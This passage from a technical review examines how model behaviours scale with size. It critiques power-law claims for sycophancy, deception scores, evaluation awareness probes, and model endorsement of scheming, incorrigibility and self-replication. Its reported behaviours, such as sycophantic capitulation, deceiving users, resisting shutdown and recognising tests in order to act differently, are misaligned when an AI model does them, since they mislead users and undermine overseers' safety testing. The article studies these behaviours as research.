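Both abilities improve at every step, yet accuracy falls well below chance before it rises. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it, but they found that the prompt could change the trend. On Into the Unknown, which asks which of two facts would help answer a question, accuracy fell from 50.4% at 1B to 36.7% at 540B. With a worked example that included step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 47.4% to 83.4%. The scoring also differed in that experiment, because the models wrote out an answer instead of choosing the more probable option.

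Wei and colleagues added one worked example, without reasoning, to the prompts for the four tasks with inverse trends. When they drew a different example at random for each question, all four trends became U-shaped or flat. When they used the same example for every question, Pattern Match Suppression remained inverse, with scores of 2.8%, 0%, 0.2% and 0.2%. The direction of a trend can therefore depend on details of the prompt.

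### GPT-4 and later models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents Hindsight Neglect as another reversal. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5, but rose to 100% with GPT-4. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, design or training data, so outsiders cannot plot its accuracy against model size. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt that GPT-4 belongs to the same series as its predecessors. Their results for it on five other tasks were mixed. GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, but on Memo Trap the version without further training scored below every GPT-3 model.

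Models from 2025 had largely solved several of the tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of the eleven. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. The experiment varied reasoning length, not model size. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning, although Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap. The failures were therefore not permanent, but these results cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of training changes or reasoning.

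Researchers still report inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. These problems make up from 3.9% of the questions in one benchmark to 11.3% in another. The paper covers 11 Llama models, 5 Qwen, 3 Gemma and 2 Mistral, and finds the pattern within families. On the 115 problems, the smaller Llama models scored 48–68% and the larger ones 41–54%.

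Selection could produce much of this pattern. Suppose three small and three large models each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. By chance, the small models would still give at least two more correct answers than the large ones on about 6% of questions. Averaging over only those questions would make the large models look much worse, even though all six are equally accurate. The 6% is only a rough guide because real models' errors are not independent. A convincing test would choose the questions with one set of models and measure the trend with another, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did with its private models.

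### Double descent

A reversal in the middle of a size range can also be so narrow that measuring only widely spaced sizes would miss it. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that as neural networks grow, their performance on new data can get worse and then improve again. The name comes from the error curve, which falls, rises to a peak and falls a second time.

The standard example comes from *Deep Double Descent*, which trains versions of the image classifier ResNet18 at widths up to 64, the width of the ordinary ResNet18. Each network trains for 4,000 passes through the data, with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong.

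The peak occurs where a network is only just able to fit its training set, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains. At that size, the network has very little freedom in how it fits the examples, including mislabeled ones, and it can predict poorly on other data. Larger networks can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find one that works better on new data. *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) illustrates this with a degree-1,000 polynomial. When trained gradually, it passes through every data point and still follows the true curve closely.

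Suppose the test error is 0.40 at width 4, 0.36 at 6, 0.43 at 10, 0.34 at 16 and 0.28 at 64. A researcher who measured only widths 4, 16 and 64 would see steady improvement and could fit a convincing power law. Adding widths 6 and 10 would reveal a peak at width 10. The power law might still predict the error at width 128 quite well, but it would badly underestimate the error at width 10.

The double descent peak is unlikely to appear in the pretraining loss of language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers no longer expect it when training stops before the network has fully fitted its data, and that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. The smooth loss on the dense grids is consistent with this. Double descent still shows that a real, repeatable reversal can occupy a small part of the size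 range, so a study that measures only a few sizes could miss it.

### A power law with breaks

The joined power-law segments that Caballero and colleagues propose, which they call a broken neural scaling law, can describe all these shapes. The formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here x is the quantity that researchers increase, such as model size, and ∏ means that the terms for all n breaks are multiplied together. The constants have these roles:

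| Constant | What it sets |
|---|---|
| a | The floor, or for a score that rises, the ceiling |
| b | The overall level |
| c₀ | The exponent of the first segment |
| dᵢ | The value of x at which break i occurs |
| cᵢ | How much the exponent changes at break i |
| fᵢ | How gradual break i is, with smaller values giving a sharper bend |

With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor. With one break, the slope of y − a on logarithmic axes changes from −c₀ to −(c₀ + c₁), and the curve reverses if the two slopes have opposite signs. The curve with two terms is an exact example, with a = 0, b = 0.5, c₀ = 0.5, c₁ = −0.9, d₁ = 12.9 and f₁ = 1.11. The break is at the size where the shrinking and growing terms are equal, slightly before the lowest point of the curve.

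Caballero and colleagues compared their broken scaling law with four simpler formulas. The broken law extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. The image tasks varied the amount of training data rather than model size, so they provide only indirect evidence about model families. The broken law also had no overall advantage on Krajewski and colleagues' benchmarks.

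The formula has three constants, plus three more for each break. With one break it has six, so a family with six model sizes provides only as many points as constants, leaving none to test the fit. Most released families have fewer than six sizes.

A more serious limit is that measurements on one side of a break may contain almost no trace of it. In the two-term curve, the growing term contributes only 1.2% of the total at a size of 0.1. Variation between training runs could easily hide this, so a researcher who measured only sizes up to 0.1 would see a plain power law and have no reason to expect a reversal. A flexible formula can represent the break, but many different breaks would fit the data equally well.

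In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to several quantities at once, such as model size, data and training steps. They also tested extrapolation on a simulated scaling curve with no noise, as if they had averaged over unlimited training runs. Even then, they could extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to it. Measuring small models more precisely therefore can't replace measuring larger ones.

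Their extension also lets the position of a break depend on more than size. With model size N and data D, one part of the law has the form

K = b N^(−p) D^(−q) × (1 + (N^r D^s / d)^|1/f|)^(−f)

The break occurs where N^r D^s = d. If r and s are equal, a family trained on ten times as much data reaches the break at a tenth of the size. Two families that follow the same law could then reverse at very different sizes, and would appear to follow different laws when plotted against size alone. *RoboJEPA* (2026), on models for robotics, points out that the one-break formula for compute instead assumes that size and data affect the loss only through total compute.

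The full law adds terms for overfitting and for poorly chosen training settings. It extrapolated best on eight of nine sets of language results. On the loss of the original Chinchilla runs, its typical error was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for a formula with separate size and data terms. Caballero and colleagues also report that reversals in their data always seemed to be sums of two power laws, like the example above. Their main examples are overfitting and settings such as the learning rate, so this may not hold across model sizes. Like the original, the full law can fit almost any smooth trend if it has enough breaks, so its extrapolation results matter much more than a close fit.

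### A reversal claimed from two models

Even a real difference between models can be mistaken for a trend when very few models are compared. Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, reports inverse scaling in sycophancy. The models received mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated, and the measure was how often they gave that answer. On the 100 problems with the longest solutions, GPT-3.5 gave the user's wrong answer 0 times and GPT-5.1 gave it 8 times.

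A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two models had the same true rate. But the models are from different generations and differ in design, data and training as well as scale. OpenAI has not published their sizes. The comparison shows that one model gave in more often than the other on these problems, but it is almost no evidence of how the rate changes with model size.

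The order also depended on the difficulty of the problems. Chang ran further tests in which a second model checked each answer and could ask for another attempt. The ranges cover three different checkers:

| Model | 100 hard problems | 500 easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 24–32% |
| GPT-4o | 0–1% | 0.2–1.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3–4% | 0.2–0.4% |

The newest model was the most sycophantic on the hard problems, but GPT-3.5 was by far the most sycophantic on the easier ones. In other results on the easier set, where neither model had a checker, GPT-3.5 adopted the wrong answer 68–87% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 11.4% of the time, although GPT-5.1's prompt told it to trust its own calculation over the user's. Chang also lists a rate of 0% for GPT-3.5 with a checker on the easier set, which conflicts with the table.

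Chang's explanation is that a model has to be capable enough to justify a wrong answer, and that GPT-3.5 could not do this on hard problems. That is possible, but a weak model might also make so many of its own errors that it rarely gives the user's number. Neither explanation supports a general claim that sycophancy rises with capability. A mix of easy and hard problems could produce a rising, falling or level trend, depending on the proportions.

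### What to do with a family that reverses

Researchers who find a reversal in one model family have to decide whether to include that family in the scaling law. Leaving it out is the simplest choice and the easiest to abuse. It is reasonable if they can identify a fault without looking at the trend, such as a wrong answer key or a training run whose loss spiked. If they leave the family out only because it does not fit, the remaining families will follow a power law partly because the researchers chose them that way. A claimed power law for evaluation awareness excludes Qwen models, which raises the question of whether leaving them out was justified.

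Changing the metric can be appropriate when the score itself causes the reversal. Modus Tollens needs questions whose correct answer is "No", which would show whether models had learned anything about the argument. But a new metric can also hide a real decline, since smoother scores sometimes improve for unrelated reasons. Reporting both scores lets readers see whether the result depends on the metric.

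Splitting the score into parts gives the most insight into why a trend reversed. For NeQA, researchers could ask each question with and without the word "not" to see whether larger models know the facts but miss the negation. In the sycophancy test, they could measure separately whether a model can solve the problem on its own and whether it abandons a correct answer. Each part may follow a simple curve even if the total does not. Wei and colleagues caution that the parts can interact, so a model's score on the distractor task alone may not show how much that task affects performance on the real one.

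A related approach tracks the gap between two scores. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) does this with models trained on 10^18 to 10^20 operations, to find which gaps close with scale and which persist or widen. The average score can rise even as a gap widens. McKenzie and colleagues describe such a case in Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Larger versions wrote correct programs more often whether or not the prompt contained subtle bugs, but the gap between the two conditions grew.

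A broken power law can describe the reversal without discarding any data. It is worth fitting when a family has more sizes than the formula has constants, with several sizes on each side of the reversal, and when at least one larger model is available to test the prediction. With four or five sizes, the fitted break depends mostly on the choice of formula.

Most released families have too few sizes for that, so the safest option is to plot each family separately, with every size marked and an estimate of the noise. These plots don't give a single exponent or a forecast for the next model, but they preserve the reversal, which a pooled fit would average out. They also show other researchers which sizes to train or test to find out whether the reversal is real.

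## What else changes between the sizes of a released family

Plotting each family separately removes the differences between developers, but models within one family can also differ in more than size. Developers want each model to be as good as possible for its cost, so they often train the small ones differently from the large ones. A bend or dip in a family's curve may therefore come from a change in training rather than in size.

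### Training differences in five families

Distillation and pruning are two common ways to build a small model from a larger one. In distillation, developers train the small model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to possible next tokens, instead of training it only on the token that came next. They can do this in pretraining or in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. In pruning, developers delete parts of a trained model and then train what remains.

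The table compares five families of open models. The rows for Google's models draw on the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and the rows for Alibaba's models draw on the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Llama 3.2 row draws on Meta's description of its text models. T stands for trillion.

| Family | Sizes | Training tokens | Distilled or pruned in pretraining | Post-training |
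|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2T, 8T, 13T | 2B and 9B distilled; 27B trained from scratch | Answers written mostly by a larger model, then reinforcement learning |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2T, 4T, 12T, 14T | All distilled | Distillation from a larger model, then reinforcement learning |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | Up to 9T | Both pruned from an 8B model, then distilled | Example answers, then training on preferred answers |
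| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 18T dataset | None reported | Example answers, then two stages of reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B; also 30B and 235B | 36T | None reported | Four stages for 32B and 235B; the rest distilled from those two |

Gemma 2 has the clearest break, because Google distilled the two smaller models and not the largest. An experiment in *Gemma 2* indicates how much this could matter. The team trained three small models both ways, with a 7B teacher, and measured perplexity, which is lower for better models:

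| Size | From scratch | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 |
| 400M | 19 | 17 |
| 1B | 17 | 15 |

Perplexity falls at every step in both columns. But if a developer distilled only the two smaller models, as Google did with Gemma 2, the family would have perplexities of 21, 17 and 17, and perplexity would seem to stop improving at 400 million parameters.

The error rate of the released Gemma 2 models on MMLU shows a similar bend. It is 47.8% at 2B, 28.7% at 9B and 24.8% at 27B, which gives an exponent of 0.40 between the first two models and 0.14 between the last two. Larger models may gain less, but the 9B model also had four times as much training data as the 2B model, and the 27B model was trained without distillation. Three models are too few to separate these causes. For the same reason, the steady decline in the evaluation-awareness signal that Manek found across the three Gemma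 2 sizes cannot be attributed to size alone.

Gemma 3 is more consistent, since Google distilled every size. However, the largest model had seven times as much training data as the smallest, so a slope fitted to this family partly measures the effect of data. The 1B model also cannot process images, and it accepts at most 32,000 tokens of input, while the others accept 128,000. The models' relative sizes also depend on whether embedding parameters are counted. The 4B model is 3.9 times as large as the 1B model with embeddings and 4.6 times as large without them. Kaplan and colleagues had to exclude these parameters to get a clean trend, and they make up 30% of the language parameters in the 1B model and 5% in the 27B model.

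The Qwen Team pretrained all sizes of Qwen3 on the same 36 trillion tokens but post-trained them differently. It gave the 32B and 235B models a full four-stage post-training and distilled the others from them, which took about a tenth of the computing time. The pretrained versions therefore make a fairer comparison of sizes than the post-trained ones. In the earlier Qwen2 family, the pretraining data differed between sizes. According to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the 0.5B model was trained on a 12-trillion-token dataset and the other standard models on a higher-quality one of 7 trillion.

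### Seven sizes with a shared recipe

Qwen2.5 comes closest to a clean comparison because its seven sizes share a dataset and a recipe. The Qwen Team published benchmark scores for the pretrained version of each size. The table gives the error rate on MMLU, a plain power law fitted to it, and the scores on TruthfulQA and GPQA. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, and GPQA contains hard science questions. All figures are percentages.

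| Size | MMLU error | Power-law fit | TruthfulQA score | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 52.5 | 53.2 | 40.2 | 24.8 |
| 1.5B | 39.1 | 39.3 | 46.6 | 24.2 |
| 3B | 34.4 | 32.5 | 48.9 | 26.3 |
| 7B | 25.8 | 25.8 | 56.4 | 36.4 |
| 14B | 20.3 | 21.3 | 58.4 | 32.8 |
| 32B | 16.7 | 17.0 | 57.8 | 48.0 |
| 72B | 13.9 | 13.6 | 60.4 | 45.9 |

The fitted exponent for MMLU is 0.28, with an R² of 0.995. The largest miss is about 6%, at 3B, and the residuals show no consistent bend. Correcting for guessing would divide every error by 0.75, which changes the constant but not the exponent. The fit is good evidence that a benchmark can follow a power law across many sizes of one released family. But the same models do not follow a power law on GPQA. The three smallest score about 25%, the chance level, and the score then falls from 7B to 14B and from 32B to 72B. GPQA has only a few hundred questions,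 so sampling error could explain both drops.

Even the Qwen2.5 models differ in more than size. The 7B model has 28 layers, fewer than the 3B model's 36. The three smallest models use one embedding table for both input and output, while the others use two. These three also accept shorter inputs.

Researchers have built other families specifically for comparison. Every Pythia model was trained on the same text in the same order. The DataDecide models share a design and vary systematically in size, training text and random seed. These suites give much better control, but most of their models are small by current standards. The models are also only pretrained, so researchers cannot use them to study how size affects behaviour that depends on post-training, such as an assistant's sycophancy.

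### Sycophancy as two separate quantities

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested sycophancy in 56 models from the five families above and OLMo 2, another open family. The models had 0.3 to 32 billion parameters and included both pretrained versions and instruction-tuned ones, which had gone through post-training. Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of size. According to De Marez and colleagues, Çelebi and colleagues found that larger models in a family resisted pressure better, while Anagnostidis and Bulian found that larger Llama 2 chat models were easier to influence.

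Each question offered a true answer and a plausible false one. De Marez and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer in its own words at least once in 20 attempts, and only pairs of answers for which it preferred the true one without pressure. They then added one of 13 kinds of social framing to the prompt. Eight favoured the false answer:

| Framing | Share of answers that flipped to the false one |
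|---|---|
| An expert endorses the false answer | 55% |
| The user is very sure of it | 47% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| The user is fairly sure of it | 34% |
| The user offers a reward for it | 33% |
| The user is unsure but leans towards it | 24% |
| A majority endorses it | 21% |
| The user is very unsure but suggests it | 17% |

The other five were controls that endorsed no answer, such as a user who only mentions being a professor. Each flipped fewer than 1% of answers, so the models were responding to the endorsement and not to the social setting alone.

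A flip depends on how strongly the model preferred the truth beforehand and on how far the pressure moved it. De Marez and colleagues measure the preference as

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

A positive S means that the model favours the truth. Let S₀ be its value without pressure, S_t its value under pressure, and ΔS = S_t − S₀ the shift. An answer flips when S₀ is positive and S_t is negative, which happens when the shift towards the false answer is larger than S₀. The difference between two models under the same pressure then splits into two parts:

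S_t(2) − S_t(1) = [S₀(2) − S₀(1)] + [ΔS(2) − ΔS(1)]

The first bracket is the difference in preference for the truth, and the second is the difference in sensitivity to pressure. Suppose a small and a large model give these results on one question:

| | S₀ | Shift under pressure | S_t | Chance of the true answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 73%, 38% |
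| Large model | 2.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 88%, 38% |

Both models switch away from the true answer under pressure. The large model initially favored the true answer more strongly, but the pressure also shifted it further. These two differences cancel exactly, so measuring only how often each model switches would show no effect of size.

### What size does with and without instruction tuning

The two changes also offset each other in the pretrained models, but not completely. De Marez and colleagues compared the smallest and largest models in each family on the same questions. The table gives the median change in each quantity from smallest to largest. A positive sensitivity term means pressure moved the larger model less. The first two columns do not add up exactly to the third because all three are medians.

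| Version | Preference for the truth | Sensitivity term | S under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | +2.88 | −0.85 | +2.19 |
| Instruction-tuned | +7.68 | +1.44 | +9.55 |

Larger pretrained models favored the truth more strongly, but pressure typically shifted them slightly more than it shifted smaller ones. Their flip rates had no significant correlation with size. On individual questions, however, the larger pretrained model had the higher S under pressure in 81% of comparisons. Only the smaller model flipped in 716 cases, and only the larger one flipped in 129.

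The flat flip rate may also partly reflect how De Marez and colleagues chose the questions. They tested each model only on pairs of answers where it already favored the true one, so a larger model's set could include harder questions that the smaller model got wrong. The larger model might favor the true answer only slightly on those questions, which would raise its flip rate. The question-by-question comparison avoids this problem because it uses only questions that both models got right.

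In the instruction-tuned models, both parts improved with size, and flip rates clearly fell. Their rank correlation with size was −0.70 or stronger whether the model initially preferred the truth weakly or strongly. That correlation pools the families, but the comparison within families agrees with it, since the larger model had the higher S under pressure 94% of the time.

Instruction tuning also had different effects on small and large models. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on worst-case flip rate, the rate under whichever kind of pressure produced the most flips. The instruction-tuned version was more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Below 7 billion parameters, instruction tuning typically raised the worst-case flip rate by 42 percentage points where it hurt and lowered it by 9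 where it helped.

The sixth exception was Qwen3-14B, which became more vulnerable after instruction tuning even though it is well above that size. The Qwen Team produced the 14B assistant by distillation, but they used the same method for the 0.6B to 8B assistants, so distillation alone does not explain why the 14B model differs. De Marez and colleagues do not identify a cause, and with only one model at 14B, the result could be due to chance.

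Only Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 had a size above which instruction tuning consistently helped. In the other four families, its effect oscillated, improving between some sizes and worsening between others. That effect is the difference in flip rate between the tuned and untuned versions of each model, so the flip rate itself did not necessarily rise and fall. The evidence of oscillation is also weak for Llama 3.2, which has only two text-only sizes. Still, a researcher who tested only two sizes of Qwen3 could conclude that instruction tuning becomes either more protective or less protective with size, depending on which two they chose.

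Across all the matched pairs, instruction tuning reduced flips from 23.3% to 16.3% on identical items. Most of this reduction came from a stronger preference for the truth. S varied almost four times as widely in the instruction-tuned models, and after correcting for this, De Marez and colleagues found no clear overall difference in sensitivity to pressure. Instruction tuning cut flips by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief, but by only 0.7 points when the user offered a reward. These comparisons involve many thousands of observations but only 87 distinct questions, so the results may not carry over to other subjects.

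De Marez and colleagues did not set out to test a power law, but their regression contains one. It makes the logarithm of the odds of flipping a straight-line function of the logarithm of size. If F is the worst-case flip rate, then

F / (1 − F) = C N^(−α)

Each family has its own C, but all families share the same α for a given kind of training. This is stricter than the claim that families share a form and have their own constants. Even with a separate constant for each family, the fit had an R² of 0.48, so it left about half of the variation between models unexplained. Size was the most important predictor in the regression, but a smooth power law describes these models poorly.

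### Risk behaviours in controlled models

The 255 models trained for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* allow a cleaner test of size, at least before post-training. The researchers trained 85 models on each of three datasets, using the same design and fixed rules for the learning rate and other training settings. At each compute budget, they trained several sizes, with smaller models getting more data, and used the best combination. The trends therefore describe growth in compute, with size and data increasing together.

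The paper tracks the ratio between two errors. If each error follows a power law in compute, their ratio does too, and its exponent is the difference between their exponents. On MMLU questions, models trained on openly licensed text began with a loss 29% higher in the humanities than in science and mathematics. With a hundred times the compute, the gap was under 5%. For models trained on filtered web text, the gap shrank only from 21% to 12%. Two families can have the same design and sizes and still improve at different rates, which may be one reason Wu and Wei found different slopes for probe error in different families.

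The researchers also measured how much probability the models gave to answers that express risky tendencies, using tests written by an Anthropic model. As compute grew, the models became more likely to endorse self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. Two other groups of behaviours changed little or declined. Scheming covers statements such as being willing to deceive a user, and incorrigibility covers resisting shutdown or human oversight. The table gives the change in probability, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in compute:

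| Training text | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Filtered web text | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Web text plus machine-written rephrasings | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Even the largest of these effects is less than one percentage point over the whole hundredfold range of compute. The most compute-intensive models used 10^20 operations, about 400 times less than a 7B model trained on a trillion tokens. The tests also measure agreement with written statements, which is weak evidence about what a model would do. Most important for scaling, the slope for incorrigibility differed more than tenfold between training texts, even with the same design and range of compute.

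Even when training is controlled, how well scale predicts loss can depend on how the benchmark is scored. When the researchers scored MMLU by the probability of the answer's letter, scale explained 28% of the variation in loss. When they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer, it explained 61%. The top accuracy was almost the same with both methods.

### How pooling creates and hides trends

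Many studies of behaviour include only one or two models from each family and fit a single line through all of them. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) did this for deception in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*. They gave models a list of facts about who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. The deceptive behaviour score counts how often a model wrongly says that a broken chain is complete but then correctly answers a simpler question about the missing link. The deceptive intention score measures whether the model is more accurate on complete chains or on broken ones.

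Both scores tended to fall as model size increased, with R² values of 0.34 for behaviour and 0.36 for intention. Wu and colleagues describe the trend as not particularly strong. It is based on eight open models from six companies. With eight points, an R² below about 0.50 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A larger model may also score better simply because it follows long chains better. The researchers acknowledge that neither score alone can establish deception.

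The trend also depends on how one counts parameters. Three of the eight are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. It is the fourth largest of the eight by total parameters but the smallest by parameters in use.

Pooling would be a problem even with more models and an agreed measure of size. Suppose researchers measure how often models give in to a user in two different tests. Each test covers three families with two sizes each:

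| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, 1B | 60% | 45% |
| Family A, 3B | 65% | 29% |
| Family B, 9B | 40% | 48% |
| Family B, 27B | 45% | 32% |
| Family C, 81B | 20% | 51% |
| Family C, 243B | 25% | 35% |

In test 1, a line fitted to the rates of all six models falls steeply with the logarithm of size (R² of 0.81), even though the rate rises by 5 points with size within every family. The pooled line falls because the families with larger models have lower rates overall, perhaps because their developers trained them more carefully. In test 2, the pooled line is flat (R² of 0), although the rate falls by 16 points with size within every family.

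Real families differ in ways that can produce such gaps. Liu and colleagues found that models with more computer code in their training text did better at programming and worse on several language tasks, after allowing for model size and amount of data. They then trained 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures, which largely confirmed this trade-off. TruthfulQA scores also appeared to follow a U shape across their 92 pooled models. In Qwen2.5, the score rises with each increase in size except from 14B to 32B, where it drops 0.6 points. The U shape may therefore come from differences between families.

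Giving each family its own constant in the regression, as De Marez and colleagues did, recovers the example's rise of 5 points in test 1 and fall of 16 in test 2. But this needs at least two sizes per family, and among the eight models in the deception plot, only Qwen3 has two. It also cannot correct for training differences within a family, such as those between the two Qwen3 models. The 235B model went through the full four-stage post-training, while the Qwen Team distilled the 30B model from a larger one.

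## Evaluation awareness: a claimed power law and its rebuttal

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Two studies used nearly the same method to measure it but reached opposite conclusions about whether it follows a power law in model size. A reliable scaling law would be useful because safety tests are less informative if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

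### A probe built from 203 pairs of answers

Both studies follow *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to the model that it is, so that paper looked instead at the model's activations, the numbers a network computes for each token at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from these numbers by multiplying each one by a fixed weight and adding up the results.

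The weights come from 203 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation. Each question appears once with the answer that fits a test and once with the opposite answer. At every layer, the researchers average the activations at the answer token over each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1:

v = (mean for "test" answers − mean for "deployment" answers) / length of the difference

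They score a new prompt by multiplying the activations at each token by the weights in v, adding up the products, and averaging the totals over all tokens. This requires no further training.

The test set contains 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half typical of evaluations and half typical of real use. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers compute the AUROC for each layer and report the highest.

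For Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, the probe's best score was 0.816, at layer 23. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with the scores for a random direction at the same layer (0.517), prompt length (0.584) and the number of special characters (0.598). The probe therefore picks up more than length. But they chose the layer using the same 400 prompts on which they calculated the score, which biases the score upward. Both later studies did the same.

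### The claim of September 2025

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* applies this method to instruction-tuned models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It plots each model's largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 against size. The paper describes the result as a clear power law and the differences between families as minor. However, its text gives no exponent, R² or comparison with another formula, and the plot has only a "smoothed trend line".

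The number of models is also unclear. The paper announces 15 models from four families but lists about ten:

| Family | Sizes listed |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27B, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
| Phi-3 | 3.6B, 14B |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B |
| GPT-OSS | 20B |

The Qwen 2.5 models, which the main analysis leaves out, might account for the difference. GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to place on the size axis because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses under a fifth of its parameters for each token. Its score varied substantially between three chat templates (the formats that mark where a user's message begins and ends), so changing the template can move a point on the plot even when the model stays the same.

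Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show a curve, and its largest model, 27B, is an outlier. It scored best at layer 3, unlike the rest of its family. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training might have suppressed the signal, but say they have no direct evidence. Qwen 2.5 32B behaved similarly, scoring best at layer 2.

They kept Gemma 3 27B but excluded the Qwen family, partly because of earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training, and partly because the smaller Qwen models showed unusually strong awareness, in different layers from other families. They acknowledge in the appendix that Qwen does not follow the expected increase with size. In a forum post, *evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, the same team still described the project as a study of Qwen and Llama models, so Qwen was probably part of the original plan. Excluding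 Qwen partly because of its results weakens the claim that the law holds across families.

### Trying the power law on published scores

A later paper reports enough data to try the fit that the first one omits. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) lists the AUROC at every layer for six models, using the same kind of probe and SAD prompts. Chaudhary worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

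| Model | Highest AUROC | Lowest AUROC | Largest distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Phi-3 Medium (14B) | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The distance does rise with size here. A power law fitted to the six points has an exponent of 0.31 and an R² of 0.86. But a straight line, with distance rising by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in size, has an R² of 0.85. The two can be compared at 70 billion parameters, where Nguyen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.82:

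| Curve | Predicted AUROC at 70B |
|---|---|
| Power law | 0.99 |
| Straight line in the logarithm of size | 0.88 |

Both predictions are too high, and the power law misses by more. The fitted power law also cannot hold beyond about 77 billion parameters, where the predicted distance from 0.5 reaches its maximum of 0.5. The fit depends heavily on the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B. Without it, the exponent falls to 0.19 and the prediction for 70B falls to 0.88. Six models from three families are far too few to determine the form of the curve, but they show that a rising trend in this range is not enough to support a power law or a forecast from it.

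### Eleven models in three families

Manek tested the claim in June 2026 on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. The table gives the results. Depth is the position of the best layer, from near 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. For the direct question, Manek asked each model to label the same 400 prompts as "evaluation" or "deployment". Accuracy counts only replies with a usable label, and the last column gives the share of replies that had one.

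| Model | Peak AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked | Usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% | 100% |
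| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% | 97.5% |

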